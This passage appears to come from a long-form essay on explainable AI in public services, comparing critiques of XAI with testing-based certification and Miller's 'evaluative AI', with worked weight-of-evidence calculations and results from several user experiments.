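Engineers and policymakers also want different things from XAI. Brookings compared the goals in an engineering survey, an overview of DARPA's programme and a policy briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The engineering goals included better control and performance, and engineers expect to keep changing a system. The policy goals included protection against bias, compliance with rules and a say for the people affected, which are easier to secure if the system stays the same. A tool can therefore meet all the engineers' goals without helping the people it affects.

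Three documents are weak evidence about whole professions, but interviews with practitioners support the comparison. Twenty design specialists at IBM said in 2020 that XAI techniques largely failed to meet users' expectations, and that explaining a model could conflict with protecting company data. Partnership on AI's *Explainable AI in Practice* similarly concludes that the techniques do not yet let practitioners give meaningful explanations.

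Martens and colleagues worry more about motives, because whoever gives an explanation can pick the most convenient of several true ones. They imagine a carmaker that blames a self-driving car's crash on poor roads and human error and leaves out the car's delayed braking. A benefits agency has a similar incentive, because it keeps more money when fewer people appeal. These examples are invented, so they show how explanations could mislead but not how often they do. Martens and colleagues support legal proposals that would make developers of XAI disclose its risks to regulators in advance, instead of leaving users to discover them.

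Pamuk thinks even an honest explanation can leave people more dependent on others. From a counterfactual, a person can learn how to get what she wants, but she gets no way to question the terms. Suppose parents could learn from Allegheny County's tool what would lower their risk score, which might include giving up alcohol, getting mental health treatment or moving house. Parents afraid of losing a child would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. The explanation would help them reach their goal, but it would also give the state more power over their lives.

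Publishing the technical details would make citizens depend on experts to interpret charts and weights, and those experts often work for the company that built the system.

Pamuk therefore wants officials to justify the whole system in public. They would say why they set it up, what they designed it to predict, how they weighed one kind of error against another, and which groups gained or lost. In March 2025 the US government announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoke visas. Students would learn from a counterfactual explanation which phrases to delete. To justify the system, officials would have to say how its developers defined support for terrorism and whether students from some countries lost their visas more often.

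This would give campaigners evidence for their case, but the kitchen hand would still need to know why she was refused. The exam students could also compare their grades because they received them together, whereas people wrongly flagged by a fraud model seldom know one another. Public argument does not guarantee a result either, since Robodebt continued for nearly three years after critics had identified its fault. If officials say that their system treats all groups equally, an expert will have to check.

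### Testing instead of explaining

*Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, discusses whether explanation or testing is the better basis for trust. It uses a question from Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's chief decision scientist, who in 2018 asked people to choose between two spaceships. One came with exact equations for how it worked but had never flown. Nobody knew how the other flew, but it had passed its tests and flown successfully for years.

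In a February 2026 paper, Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty researchers from universities and companies, argue that governments, companies and researchers should build users' trust through testing instead of post-hoc explanations. They say a detailed explanation of a complex model overwhelms its readers, while one simple enough to follow leaves out or distorts what the model did. In their view, better screens or expert reviewers would not fix this underlying problem.

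They also extend their argument that a perfect copy of an opaque model would leave nothing to explain. If the copy is imperfect, they say, explaining the gap between the two models would take a third model, then a fourth, and so on without end.

An agency that uses a second model to explain the first does not need a third to explain what the second leaves out. It can measure how often the two models agree on real claims and decide whether that is good enough for the purpose. A street map also omits most of a city, and people can use it without another map to explain the omissions.

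The critics' more worrying evidence comes from an experiment with 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations therefore failed as a safeguard, but it is unclear whether they made matters worse, because the 9.1-point drop includes the harm from the biased advice itself.

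The paper instead proposes that qualified experts test and certify AI systems, with review panels, standard tests and records that others can audit. Similarly, people have safely used paracetamol for over a century although scientists do not fully understand how it works, and most patients rely on doctors and pharmacists without studying pharmacology.

Testing would show the benefits agency that three in four of the fraud model's flags are wrong, which no explanation of a single score could show. But it would not show whether the kitchen hand's flag is one of them. Unlike a patient offered a drug, she also cannot refuse the agency's decision, and the law entitles her to reasons for it. Certification would also increase the dependence on experts that concerns Pamuk. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that experts can be biased, cause delays and be influenced by powerful interests.

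### The defence

Even critics such as Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools help developers find faults in models, and they want to keep the tools for that purpose under another name. Helping developers in this way may be the most valuable thing XAI does for claimants. If a developer uses SHAP to discover that a fraud model relies on a recording error, and corrects it, thousands of people may avoid being wrongly flagged, even if they never see an explanation themselves.

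Pamuk likewise accepts that transparency can expose errors and support appeals, and objects mainly to relying on it alone. CK, the woman refused a phone contract, could point out that the explanation she received contradicted the refusal. Defenders lack a count of how many more wrong decisions people get overturned when the letters they receive explain the decisions.

Defenders also blame the way developers design explanations. An article in Communications of the ACM draws on de Bruijn and colleagues but is more hopeful. It argues that XAI disappoints because technologists treat it as purely technical. It recommends starting from users' questions, such as what data a system learned from or what would change its answer, and working with psychologists, lawyers and designers. For example, the developers of the chatbot that corrected people's misreadings of charts began by interviewing laypeople.

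This defence can become an excuse, because after any failure someone can say that the designers should have consulted users more. Asking users what they like can also mislead designers. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An agency should therefore involve officials in the design but judge the result by how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

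### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, proposes changing what the software does as well as how it explains its output. Most decision-support software gives a recommendation and then justifies it. With what Miller calls "evaluative AI", the official chooses a possibility to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it, usually without recommending anything. For the kitchen hand's claim, the possibilities might be that she hid earnings or that she earned the money before she claimed.

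Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using a measure called weight of evidence. Applied to fraud, it would be

weight = log [ P(fact, if fraudulent) / P(fact, if honest) ]

A positive weight counts towards fraud and a negative one against it. Suppose 40 percent of fraudulent claimants and 20 percent of honest ones have a new address. The ratio is 2, so the weight of a new address is about 0.7. If 10 percent of fraudulent claimants and 80 percent of honest ones can produce payslips that match their story, the weight of such payslips is about −2.1.

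An agency would also have to show how common fraud is among all claims. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, a new address raises the chance of fraud only to just under 4 percent. An official who saw "0.7 towards fraud" without that information could easily overestimate the risk.

In the experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw its recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels. The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, and a lower score is better.

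| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Compared with the first group, people who saw evidence on every price agreed with wrong answers 20.6 percentage points less often, and with right answers 6.6 points less often. Even if every wrong answer they avoided became a right one, they would make more correct decisions only if the AI were right less often than

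20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6) ≈ 0.76

or 76 percent of the time. The fraud model's flags are right about 25 percent of the time, so the design might suit them well, if officials reacted as these participants did.

A second test found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some had no AI help, and others had a recommendation, evidence or both. The evaluative AI group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. Its average Brier score was the worst, at 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation, although differences of this size could be due to chance. The evaluative AI group also took about 10 seconds longer per case than either of those groups.

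The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the conflict. Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen, while people in Kornowicz's evaluative group had to open it, and only 57 of the 91 did so in every round. Kornowicz's AI was right in 15 of 20 cases, close to the accuracy at which the calculation above gives no gain. Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so their result cannot show that the design is better than no help.

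Participants in both studies were laypeople. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to diagnosing skin cancer from images, but Kornowicz noted that nobody had yet tested the tool with users.

The design can still mislead people when the evidence is misleading. In a follow-up study, the evidence for one house favoured a medium price so clearly that every participant chose it, but the right answer was high. The same could happen in a benefits office if all the evidence on the screen came from the yearly tax record.
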